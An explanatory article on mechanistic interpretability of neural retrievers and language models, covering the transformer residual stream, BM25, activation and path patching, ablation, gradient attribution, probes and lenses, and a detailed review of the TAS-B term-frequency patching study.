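# Mechanistic interpretability of retrieval and reasoning in neural search and language models

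## What does it mean to reverse-engineer retrieval and reasoning in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its output. A trained model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and researchers try to recover from them an algorithm that a person could follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. It studies language models, which predict the next word of a text. Neural search models, which score documents against a query, mostly share the same architecture, the transformer, but the *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* from the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval describes the approach as largely unexplored in search.

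*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) pairs the example search query "average snowfall nyc" with a document that reads "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." An external explanation would point to the words that the two texts share. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of the network that detect the shared words and trace how their output reaches the final score. It should also cover harder cases, such as a document that repeats "snowfall" five times or one that mentions only "snow" and "New York".

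The question "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo?" takes two steps to answer. The answer, the yen, depends on an intermediate answer, Japan, which the question doesn't name. Researchers call Japan the bridge entity. A language model may write "the country is Japan" before it answers, or it may give the answer at once. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call these explicit and implicit reasoning. For implicit reasoning, a mechanistic explanation must establish whether the network used Japan in its computation at all, and if so, in which layer and at which word, and how it got from there to the yen. The network may well not have used Japan, because "Tokyo" and "yen" often occur together in text, and a direct association between them would produce the same answer.

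### What a transformer computes

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix, in effect a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, supplies a vector for each of them. In BERT, the text encoder on which many search models build, that vector has 768 entries. The layers then revise it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision at one token position as

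h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP, or feed-forward part. The vector h is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so earlier contents remain unless a later component adds their negative. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A search model keeps the final vector or computes a relevance score from it.

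Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to produce three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" is unrelated to a search query.) The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this calculation has two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Evidence that a head attends from one "snowfall" to another therefore doesn't show what information it moves.

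An MLP works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a non-linear function and multiplying by a second matrix. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. This narrows the search for a mechanism considerably. If a model reads query and document together and its score depends on a match between two distant words, some attention head must have carried information between their positions.

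Because every component only adds, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, and a researcher can split that sum to see what each one contributed. But transformers also contain normalisation steps that rescale the vector, which Rai and colleagues leave out of their equation. BERT-type models normalise after every addition, so for them the sum holds only up to that rescaling. The contributions are also harder to separate because they have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They also report much less success with MLPs than with attention heads. In search, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) also traces only attention heads and leaves MLPs for later work.

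### Where the query meets the document

*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes how large search systems usually work in two stages. A fast retriever picks several hundred or several thousand candidates out of millions or billions of documents, and a slower reranker puts them in order. The neural models used in these stages differ in where they first combine information from the query and the document, and any mechanism that compares the two must be at or after that point.

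A dense retriever, or bi-encoder, processes the query and the document separately. The system in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) encodes passages and questions with different encoders, and the two texts interact only after the last layer, when it takes the dot product of their vectors. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) notes that there is no attention between query and document. A search engine can therefore compute all the document vectors in advance. But each vector has to work for any query, so no head in the document encoder can single out "snowfall" in response to a search for it. Chen and colleagues studied a retriever of this type, TAS-B, which has six layers of twelve heads, few enough to test one by one. A variant, ColBERT, keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each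 query token and adds up the match scores. This makes the comparison finer, but it still happens after encoding.

A cross-encoder takes the query and document as one sequence, with a special classification token in front and separator tokens marking where each text ends. Information can pass between query and document words from the first attention layer onward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score as W · h + b, where h is the final vector of the classification token and W and b are learned. Information about the match must therefore reach the classification token's position by the final layer to affect the score. Since each query-document pair needs its own pass through the network, cross-encoders are used as rerankers.

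Generative retrieval does not use a separate index. *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index* (2022) describes a model that learns to output a document's identifier from the document's text, and then to output identifiers from queries. At search time, the input contains no documents, so the model relies on what it stored in its weights during training. Explaining why a query matches a document therefore requires explaining how those weights act on the query's activations.

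A user can also prompt a language model with a query and a document and ask it to judge relevance, the setting that *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) examines. As in a cross-encoder, tokens from the two texts can interact from the first attention layer. But most such models are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the document comes first, the query's tokens can draw on the document's but not the reverse. If the question about Tokyo comes without a document, the model must recall both facts from its weights, which is closer to generative retrieval than to reranking.

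### BM25, an algorithm with named parts

It helps to have a candidate algorithm in mind before opening up a ranking model, and the usual candidate is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use in the first stage. It gives a document the sum of one contribution for each query term that the document contains. In the version that Xu and colleagues print, the contribution of a term is

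IDF × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The term frequency f is the number of times the term occurs in the document. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the term. The constant k1 usually lies between 1.2 and 2.0, and the constant b between 0.5 and 0.8.

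Suppose "snowfall" has an IDF of 3, meaning about one document in 21 contains it if we use natural logarithms, and k1 is 1.2. In a document of average length, the bracket after k1 equals 1, so a single occurrence contributes 3 × 2.2 / 2.2 = 3. The last column gives the contributions in a document twice the average length, with b at 0.75.

| Occurrences of the term | Average length | Twice the average length |
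|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 5.89 | 5.45 |

The second occurrence adds 1.13 and the third only 0.59, and the total stays below 6.6, which is IDF × (k1 + 1), however often the word is repeated. This levelling off is called saturation, and it makes sense because a page that repeats "snowfall" fifty times is hardly better evidence than one that repeats it ten times. The figures in the last column are lower because of length normalisation. A long document may repeat a word merely because its author is wordy, but it may also have more to say on the subject, so b applies only part of the correction. IDF multiplies the whole contribution, so a common word such as "average", with an IDF of perhaps 1, would contribute a third as much as "snowfall" at every count.

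BM25 matches exact words, so a document that contains only "New York" gets no score for the query "nyc". Neural rankers can handle such cases better, but they may still contain components similar to BM25's, and Lu and colleagues argue that one cross-encoder does. BM25 also resembles a dense retriever. Xu and colleagues, following a 2021 paper by Jimmy Lin, treat it as a bi-encoder whose vectors have one entry per vocabulary word, with weights computed by a formula rather than learned.

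### Present, used, and used in a particular way

A researcher might find the IDF of each query word in the activations of a neural ranker. How much this finding explains depends on which of three claims the evidence supports.

The most modest claim is that the information is present, meaning that it can be read from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict the property. *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) uses probes to look for known statistical features of retrieval inside language models that rank passages, and treats the results as a source of hypotheses. That seems right, because a vector with hundreds of entries computed from a text will carry many facts about the text that do not affect the output, and a probe cannot distinguish these from the facts that do.

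The claim that the model uses the information is causal. If it is true, changing the information inside the network while holding everything else fixed should change the output accordingly. Researchers test this by intervention, for instance by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a software framework for doing so in search models. In the Tokyo example, a researcher might replace the internal trace of Japan with that of Peru. If the model relies on the bridge entity, its answer should move from the yen towards the sol, even though the prompt still mentions Tokyo. A model can also contain information without using it. Pan and colleagues cite work in which LLaMA-2 models, a family of language models from Meta, reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it in the second step.

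A claim about the algorithm needs still more evidence. Suppose that removing the IDF information spoils the ranking. The network might multiply each word's match by its IDF, as BM25 does, or it might add a fixed bonus for rare words, or use only the rarest query word. Tests of outward behaviour are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities. For example, TFC1, one of the axioms search researchers have proposed for good ranking functions, requires that of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of a one-word query should score higher. BM25 satisfies it, but so does a bare word count with no saturation. For a stricter test, Lu and colleagues wrote an explicit approximation of the computation they attributed to their model's heads and checked how well it reconstructed the model's scores. Even a close fit needs support from interventions on the separate steps, because different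 formulas can produce nearly the same ranking on ordinary documents.

### What a full explanation owes

Researchers usually express claims about a model's algorithms as circuits. Rai and colleagues treat the model as a graph and define a circuit as a sub-graph responsible for a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes were originally features, which are properties of the input that activations encode and people can understand. Later authors also use whole components, such as attention heads, as nodes. The edges are the connections between nodes.

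The best-known small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in toy models without MLPs. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model uses two attention heads to predict "urs", the next piece of the name. At the first "urs", a previous-token head copies information about the preceding token, "D", into the residual stream. At the final "D", an induction head uses this information to attend to the first "urs", and raises that token's logit. Because an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

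This small example has everything a full explanation needs. The components are the two heads, and they are connected by information that one writes and the other reads. The function they compute is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. That description isn't specific to English or surnames, so it yields a prediction about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit, such as a string of random tokens that repeats halfway through.

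For the snowfall query, the account would list the heads that detect a match and trace their output to the relevance score. It would state how that output grows with a second and third occurrence of the matching term, and predict the scores of documents not used to find the heads. For the Tokyo question, it would locate the step that produces "Japan" and the later step that depends on it. The same pathway would have to work for capitals and currencies outside the original test set, including pairs too rare for the model to have learned as a direct association.

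## How do activation patching and related tools find a mechanism?

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. It is a standard way to find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, but Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, find many variants in the literature and little consensus on method. The choice of variant matters because two reasonable versions can identify different components.

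### Three runs and a ratio

The experiment starts from two inputs that differ in one respect. In the snowfall example, Chen and colleagues keep the query fixed and append "snowfall" to the document to make a perturbed version and a neutral "a" to make a baseline.

1. In the baseline run, the model scores the document ending in "a".
2. In the perturbed run, it scores the document ending in "snowfall", and the software saves the internal activations.
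3. In the patched run, the model scores the baseline document again, but the software overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value saved from the perturbed run. Everything downstream then recomputes as usual.

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, print the formula for the result:

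effect = (patched − baseline) / (perturbed − baseline)

In an invented example, the baseline document scores 60, the perturbed document 64 and the patched run 63, so the effect is (63 − 60) / (64 − 60) = 0.75. Patching this one activation recovers three quarters of what the extra "snowfall" added to the score. A patch with no influence gives 0 and a full recovery gives 1, but the ratio can fall outside that range. A patched score of 59 gives −0.25, and 65 gives 1.25. The effects of different components also needn't add up to 1, because if one head passes its result to another, patching either of them may recover most of the same gain.

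The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest, which may be a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP, or the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Chen and colleagues used 100 queries with 100 documents each, and TAS-B has 72 heads, so patching every head once for every document takes 720,000 runs.

Using a second input makes the test more specific than removing a component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The activations contain the sentence's language, the landmark's identity and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language. Patching therefore finds the components that deal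 with the difference between the two inputs and misses those that treat both inputs alike, even if they are important.

### What changes in search

For a language model, researchers usually measure the difference between two logits, such as those for "Rome" and "Paris". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't affect this difference. For a search model, they measure a single document's relevance score instead, so a patch that would raise every document's score equally could look important even though it leaves the ranking unchanged.

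The paired documents must also have the same length. Activations belong to token positions, so the positions have to line up, and a longer document might score differently just because of its length. The filler "a" solves both problems, but its placement matters. Van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* and found that the original code didn't place the filler as described in the original paper. Correcting the placement reduced the number of heads that stood out from four to three, so badly constructed input pairs can make a list of important heads unreliable.

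Matching inputs by length is awkward when studying the effect of length itself. Savolainen and colleagues needed a longer and a shorter document with the same number of tokens. For the longer version, they doubled the document's length by repeating the irrelevant word "guantanamo", because adding a single word had not lowered the score consistently enough. For the shorter version, they filled the same positions with padding, which the model masks out.

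The two scores must also differ enough, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If that gap is only 0.1, a chance shift of 0.3 produces an effect of 3. Partly for this reason, Van Marken and Petcu dropped one of the original experiments, in which the software replaced a query term with filler. Only about a tenth of the documents had contained the term, so many pairs were identical. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid small gaps by keeping the 100 queries whose scores changed most. For the query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", adding "Wellesley" should change the score, but adding "the" may not. This selection is sensible, but it limits the results to queries for which one added word changes the score a lot.

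Chen and colleagues choose the direction of the patch by the expected effect, always copying activations from the document that should score higher into the run on the one that should score lower. They therefore patch the baseline document when they add a query term. When they delete a term, they patch the perturbed document and swap the two documents in the formula. Savolainen and colleagues patched in the opposite direction in their length experiment, from the lower-scoring document into the higher-scoring one, so their experiment tests something different.

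### Sufficient or necessary

Denoising, in Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, patches an activation from a working run into a failing one to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches an activation from the failing run into the working one to test whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In search, the working run is the one with the higher score.

Their toy example shows how much the results of denoising and noising can differ. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". In the failing run, random words replace both. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output recovers "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the model still doesn't predict "Prize".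 Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them stops the model from predicting "Prize".

The result reverses when either of two heads can supply the same information. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. Networks contain both arrangements, so a researcher who patches in only one direction should expect to miss components.

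Denoising also tends to overstate the contribution of late components. An activation copied from layer 10 of a working run includes what the previous layers computed correctly, so restoring it can bring back the full score even if layer 10 added little. A large effect in Chen and colleagues' setup therefore shows that a head's output is enough to raise the score of the poorer document, but not that the model would fail without the head. They ran ablations as a separate check. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models, uses noising by default. Reward models score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Like search models, they output a single score, so the use of denoising in search is a convention that a researcher could reverse.

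### Path patching

Activation patching doesn't show how a component influences the output. A head in layer 2 may act on the score directly or only through a head in layer 8, and the result is the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Lu and colleagues applied it to a cross-encoder and describe it as four passes. The researcher picks a sender, the component whose influence is in question, and a later component as the receiver.

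1. Run the model on the baseline input and save the activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the baseline input with the sender's output replaced by its perturbed value. Hold all other components at their baseline values and let only the receiver recompute. Save the receiver's new output.
4. Run it on the baseline input again with that saved output in place of the receiver's own. Let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure the change in the score.

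In ordinary patching, a change to the sender spreads to every later layer, and the receiver responds to all of it. Freezing the other components in the third pass prevents this, so the only new information that reaches the receiver is what the sender itself put into the residual stream. If the receiver is the final score, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the output. Papers differ slightly in what they count as "direct". Wang and colleagues let MLPs between the two heads recompute, so an effect they call direct may have passed through an MLP.

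Researchers usually work backward from the heads that act directly on the output, making those the receivers and looking for the heads that feed them. They can also patch only the receiver's query, key or value, which shows whether a sender changes where the receiver attends or what it copies. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the heads that steer attention away from "John".

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn the method into a test for whole hypotheses. A two-layer network with residual connections computes f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x occurs four times in this expression, once for each path from input to output. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. The researcher keeps the true input on those paths, substitutes a different input on all the others, and sees how much the output changes. The result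 is

proportion explained = 1 − (change after replacing the supposedly unimportant paths) / (change after replacing every path)

They applied this to the induction circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the textbook account, the induction heads take their queries and values straight from the token embeddings and their keys from the previous-token head. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, that account explained 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also use what the first-layer heads compute from the relevant token raised the figure to 48.6%, before further refinements. So even for the best-known circuit, in a tiny model, the textbook account left out more than half of the effect on ordinary text. However, if replacing every path is disastrous, the measure's denominator is so large that even a poor hypothesis scores well.

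Path patching takes a lot of compute because the number of sender-receiver pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. It establishes a connection between a sender and a receiver. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained on different languages, points out that path patching alone only identifies important heads. Researchers still have to find out what those heads do, usually by looking at where they attend and what they write.

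### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs no second input. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is often not a neutral change because later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed that average. *reward-lens* warns that zero ablation always puts the model in a state outside those it normally encounters. If the output then collapses, the component may have mattered for the task, or the unusual state may have disrupted the model.

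Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set, which removes whatever varies within that set and keeps what is constant. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and the second John. A head's average output then still indicates that a name is at this position, but not which name occurred twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the mean would have kept the information about the repetition.

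If ablating a component hurts performance, the model depends on that component for something on these inputs. The test takes one run per component, plus the runs used to compute the average. The typical error is to treat a null result as proof that a component is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP after the first layer of GPT-2 small and the model still performed well, but when they removed all of those MLPs together, it could no longer do the task. Some heads also take over when others are ablated, which is called self-repair and makes the ablated head look less important than it is.

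### Estimates from gradients

Attribution patching avoids the separate run for each component. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to each activation, which measures how much the output would change for a very small change in that activation, and multiplies it by the actual difference between the two runs:

estimated effect = (source activation − current activation) × gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation also used in training, estimate the effect of patching every component at once. The estimate assumes that the score's slope at a component's current value stays the same all the way to the new value. Suppose a neuron adds its activation to the score, up to a maximum of 1, and its activation is 3 in the current run and 0 in the source run. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but an actual patch would lower the score by 1. *How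 BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) names such false negatives as the method's main danger. Researchers can use the method to decide where to patch first, but a low estimate is a poor reason to rule a component out.

Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up slopes along a whole path. The researcher chooses a neutral reference input x′ and moves from it to the real input x in small steps, with t running from 0 to 1. For a single neuron y, Vast and colleagues use

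NIG(y) = ∫ (∂P/∂y) × (∂y/∂t) dt

where P is the model's output. The term ∂P/∂y measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron at that point on the path, and ∂y/∂t how fast the neuron's activation is changing. A neuron gets a large value only if it changes where the output is sensitive to it. For the neuron with a ceiling of 1, the path from 0 to 3 includes the stretch where the slope isn't zero, and the total comes out at the correct value of 1.

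The weak point is the reference input, because text has no obvious equivalent of the black image that researchers can use in image recognition. For search, the ideal reference is an input that the model scores as equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant. Vast and colleagues replace the part of the text under study with padding tokens, but a different substitute could yield different values. They also sum each neuron's values over all tokens, then average over many inputs because attributions from a single input may not generalise. The result ranks neurons and heads by importance but doesn't show what any of them does.

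The table compares the compute each method needs to test every head in the most straightforward way, for one input pair in a model the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads). The 50 steps for integrated gradients are an arbitrary choice.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation, with the averages already computed | 145 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 146 | 0 |
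| Path patching, every pair of heads in different layers | 19,010 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |

These differences add up over thousands of documents and several models and collections, which limits what a study can attempt. Vast and colleagues examined three cross-encoders on data from inside and outside the training domain, but left patching out of their main experiments because it would have needed too much computation.

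### Automated circuit discovery

A program can also search for the circuit. The best-known method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with all the connections in the model and works backward from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection in turn with its value from the corrupted input, and permanently deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. The method measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the model's entire output distribution before and after. This measure penalises any deviation, including one that improves the answer, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also picks up variation irrelevant to the task.

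The program needs at least one run for every connection, and a model with 144 heads has 9,504 connections between heads in different layers alone. The outcome also depends on how large a change counts as "hardly", and on the order of deletion. Because corrupted values go into a clean run, this is a form of noising, with the same blind spot for redundant parts. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives redundancy as a drawback of that direction and uses a recursive variant that patches clean values into the corrupted run. By the logic of the Nobel example, that variant should have trouble with components that only work together. Automation saves labour, then, but the circuit it returns is a hypothesis to test like any other. (Attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features instead of whole components,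 automate a related search.)

### Probes and lenses

Probes and lenses read activations without changing them. They take little compute, and they suggest what a component might represent, which patching can't do by itself.

A probe needs one forward pass per labelled text and then a little training. The model may not use what the probe finds, and the probe can also be too powerful. A large non-linear classifier may compute a property from other information in the activation, so its success doesn't show that the activation already represents that property. A simple linear probe reduces this risk but can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form. Vast and colleagues add that probes work on whole activation vectors, so they can't single out individual neurons. Training the same probe on shuffled labels gives some idea of how much it can achieve by itself.

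The logit lens multiplies an intermediate residual stream by the model's own unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. For the question about the capital Tokyo, a researcher might look for a middle layer at which "Japan" has a high logit. This takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no training. A high logit shows that the vector would favour "Japan" if it reached the output unchanged. The usual error is to conclude from a low logit that the information is absent, when early layers may represent it in a form that the unembedding matrix isn't suited to.

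The tuned lens corrects for this with a small transformation at each layer, trained so that the layer's reading matches the model's final prediction. This usually makes early layers easier to read, but the training is an extra step, and the transformation may supply an association that the model has not yet computed.

Patchscopes is a related but more flexible method. The researcher copies the activation into a separate prompt, written so that the model will continue with a description of whatever is at that position. The answer can then be a phrase instead of a ranked list of tokens, but it is harder to interpret because the activation first passes through further layers of the model. If an activation from "Tokyo" produces the word "Japan", the model may have worked out the country while processing the separate prompt, not the original question.

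Vocabulary projections can also test what a head writes. Wang and colleagues suspected that three heads in GPT-2 small copy whichever name they attend to. They passed the vectors for names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This supports their hypothesis about what the heads do, which patching had left open. The method is less applicable to rerankers, because their last layer produces a score rather than a distribution over words.

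### From input pairs to a tested circuit

A study normally begins with the input pairs, because they determine which question it answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the claim, since an explanation that holds on one set of inputs may fail on another. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs that differ only narrowly. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the names helps locate where the model represents them, while swapping who gives the drink to whom also traces the recipient's position.

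To measure a patch's effect, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploration, because components add to logits roughly linearly. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse still, because it changes only when the answer flips, so all the credit goes to whichever component caused the flip. The logit difference can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so it is worth checking each logit separately.

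A researcher can then patch the residual stream by layer and token position to see where the relevant information is and when it moves. The next step is to patch individual heads and MLPs in those layers, using attribution patching to narrow the candidates first if the model is large. Path patching can then show how the remaining components are connected, while attention patterns, projections and probes give evidence of what each one does.

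For search models, MechIR covers the early part of this sequence. Parry and colleagues built it as an extension of TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a language model's activations during a run. MechIR adds support for dense retrievers and cross-encoders, along with tools for loading standard search collections and generating matched document pairs. The user writes a short function that alters a document, and the software patches layers or heads and plots the results. As of 2025, path patching was planned but not yet added.

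Confirming a circuit requires a different experiment from finding one. The inputs should vary in every respect the hypothesis covers. The researcher corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit, rather than patching one component at a time, and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues say a circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain all the components the model uses for it (completeness), and contain no irrelevant ones (minimality). Their circuit of 26 heads did much better than a naive alternative but failed their hardest test.

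The circuit should also work on data that wasn't used to find it. Lu and colleagues tested their linear formula for the cross-encoder's scores first on a held-out fifth of their original data and then on 12 other search collections. For the new collections, they kept the same heads and form of equation but refitted the weights on 80% of the new data, separately for each query length. A stricter test would fix the weights in advance and predict document scores in a collection the researchers had never used.

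## How does a dense retriever register that a document contains the query's words?

Chen and colleagues introduced activation patching to information retrieval in their study of TAS-B, where they tried to find which parts of the model represent how often a query word occurs in a document. TAS-B is a dense retriever and encodes each document separately from the query, so whatever it records about a word such as "snowfall" has to work for every possible query.

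Its score is the dot product of the query vector q and the document vector d, and q is the same in every run of the experiment, so the formula for the effect of a patch becomes

effect = q · (d patched − d baseline) / q · (d perturbed − d baseline)

A head gets a high value if its output moves the document vector in a direction that raises the score for this query. If the experiment finds a head that responds to a second occurrence of "snowfall", that head is responding to the document alone, and the query only determines how much the response affects the score.

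### One axiom, two tests

Retrieval axioms go back to work by Bruza and Huibers in 1994. In 2004, Fang, Tao and Zhai formulated TFC1, the axiom that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of a one-word query should score higher.

Researchers had already used such axioms to test neural rankers by their outputs. They built diagnostic datasets of document pairs that differ only in the property the axiom names, and checked which document the model scored higher. Chen and colleagues used each pair as the two inputs of a patching experiment to look for where in the network the difference in scores arises.

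For the query "average snowfall nyc", their injection test uses the pair already described, in which one copy of the document has "snowfall" added at the end and the other has the filler "a". Their replacement test changes every "snowfall" in the document to "a", and the original should score higher than the edited version. Both tests loosen the axiom slightly, because the queries have several words and only one changes in frequency.

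The queries and documents came from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries and passages. For each test, Chen and colleagues selected 100 queries from about 6,800.

They sorted the tokens into six classes to compare documents with different wording. In the snowfall document, these are the injected "snowfall", the original "snowfall", the other query words ("average" and "NYC"), all remaining words, the classification token at the start and the separator token at the end.

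### From the repeated word to the document vector

The first experiment patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one token position at a time. In the early layers, the patches that raised the score were at occurrences of the chosen query word. In the last two layers (4 and 5, counting from 0), the effect moved to the classification token, whose final vector represents the whole document.

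The design determines where this path starts and ends. Before the first layer, a correctly matched pair differs only at the injected word, so patching that position recreates the altered document and must give an effect of 1. After the last layer, only the classification token can influence the score. The experiment adds evidence about when the effect moves from the injected word to the classification token and what role other words play along the way.

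Chen and colleagues next patched the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs, and neither had much influence. Individual attention heads had more, especially 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching these heads recovered the full score difference and sometimes more.

It is odd that a single head can matter when its layer doesn't, since a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. One possible reason is that the layer experiment patched one position at a time, while the head experiment replaced a head's output at every position. Heads in the same layer may also cancel each other out, and Chen and colleagues found some heads that lowered the score when patched.

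Chen and colleagues removed the four heads in two ways, first by setting their outputs to zero and then by replacing those outputs with their average over all documents for the same query. Performance fell significantly both times, so TAS-B depends on these heads, although ablation can't show that it needs them specifically for counting words.

The attention patterns suggest that the early and middle-layer heads have different roles. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the injected word attends mainly to other copies of the same word, and the earlier copies attend back to it. Unimportant words put most of their attention on the separator token. Researchers call this a "no-op". Attention weights must add up to one, so when a head has no useful contribution to make at some position, its attention goes to a token where it has little effect. The middle-layer heads, 2.3 and 3.8, don't attend to repeated words,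 and much of their attention goes to the separator.

From this, Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage mechanism. Duplicate-token heads in the first two layers detect the repetition and write a signal into the residual stream. "Relevance composition heads" in the middle layers read the signal and build it into a representation spread over the whole document. The second stage is a conjecture, because they didn't test whether heads 2.3 and 3.8 depend on the output of heads 0.9 and 1.6. That would take path patching, which *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) later used to study cross-encoders.

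### Where the four heads have no effect

For each query, Chen and colleagues compared the most relevant 10% of documents with the least relevant 10%. The four heads had a strong effect in the first group and almost none in the second. They conclude that the heads amplify an existing relevance signal but can't create one.

There may be a simpler explanation. Every document contained at least one query word, but not necessarily the one the researchers injected, and low-ranked documents were probably more likely to lack it. If a document never mentions snowfall, for example, the injected word is its only occurrence, so there is no duplicate for a duplicate-token head to detect. Splitting the documents by whether they already contained the injected word would separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues did this for the attention patterns but not for the patching results.

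The replacement test, which should have confirmed the result from the other direction, identified no important heads. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same dependence on existing relevance could be responsible. Van Marken and Petcu give a simpler reason, which is that most pairs were identical. They counted only 1,837 replacements, in 1,029 documents. The test is therefore not evidence for or against the four heads.

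The score also depended on the injected word's position. In an example covering five queries, the average score fell as the word moved from the beginning of the document towards the end. Chen and colleagues suspect that TAS-B learned this from its training data, in which titles come before the text and tend to contain the important words. A plain count would not depend on position, and neither does BM25, so TAS-B is computing something else here.

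### The correction

After publication, Chen and colleagues found a bug in their plotting code and released a version of the paper with four corrected figures. The map of individual heads hardly changed. The same four heads stand out, though some values are slightly lower.

The maps of the residual stream changed more. In the original map, the "snowfall" already in the document mattered more than the injected one, which the paper called surprising. In the corrected map, both matter. When the researchers put the extra word at the beginning, the corrected results show that only the injected word matters.

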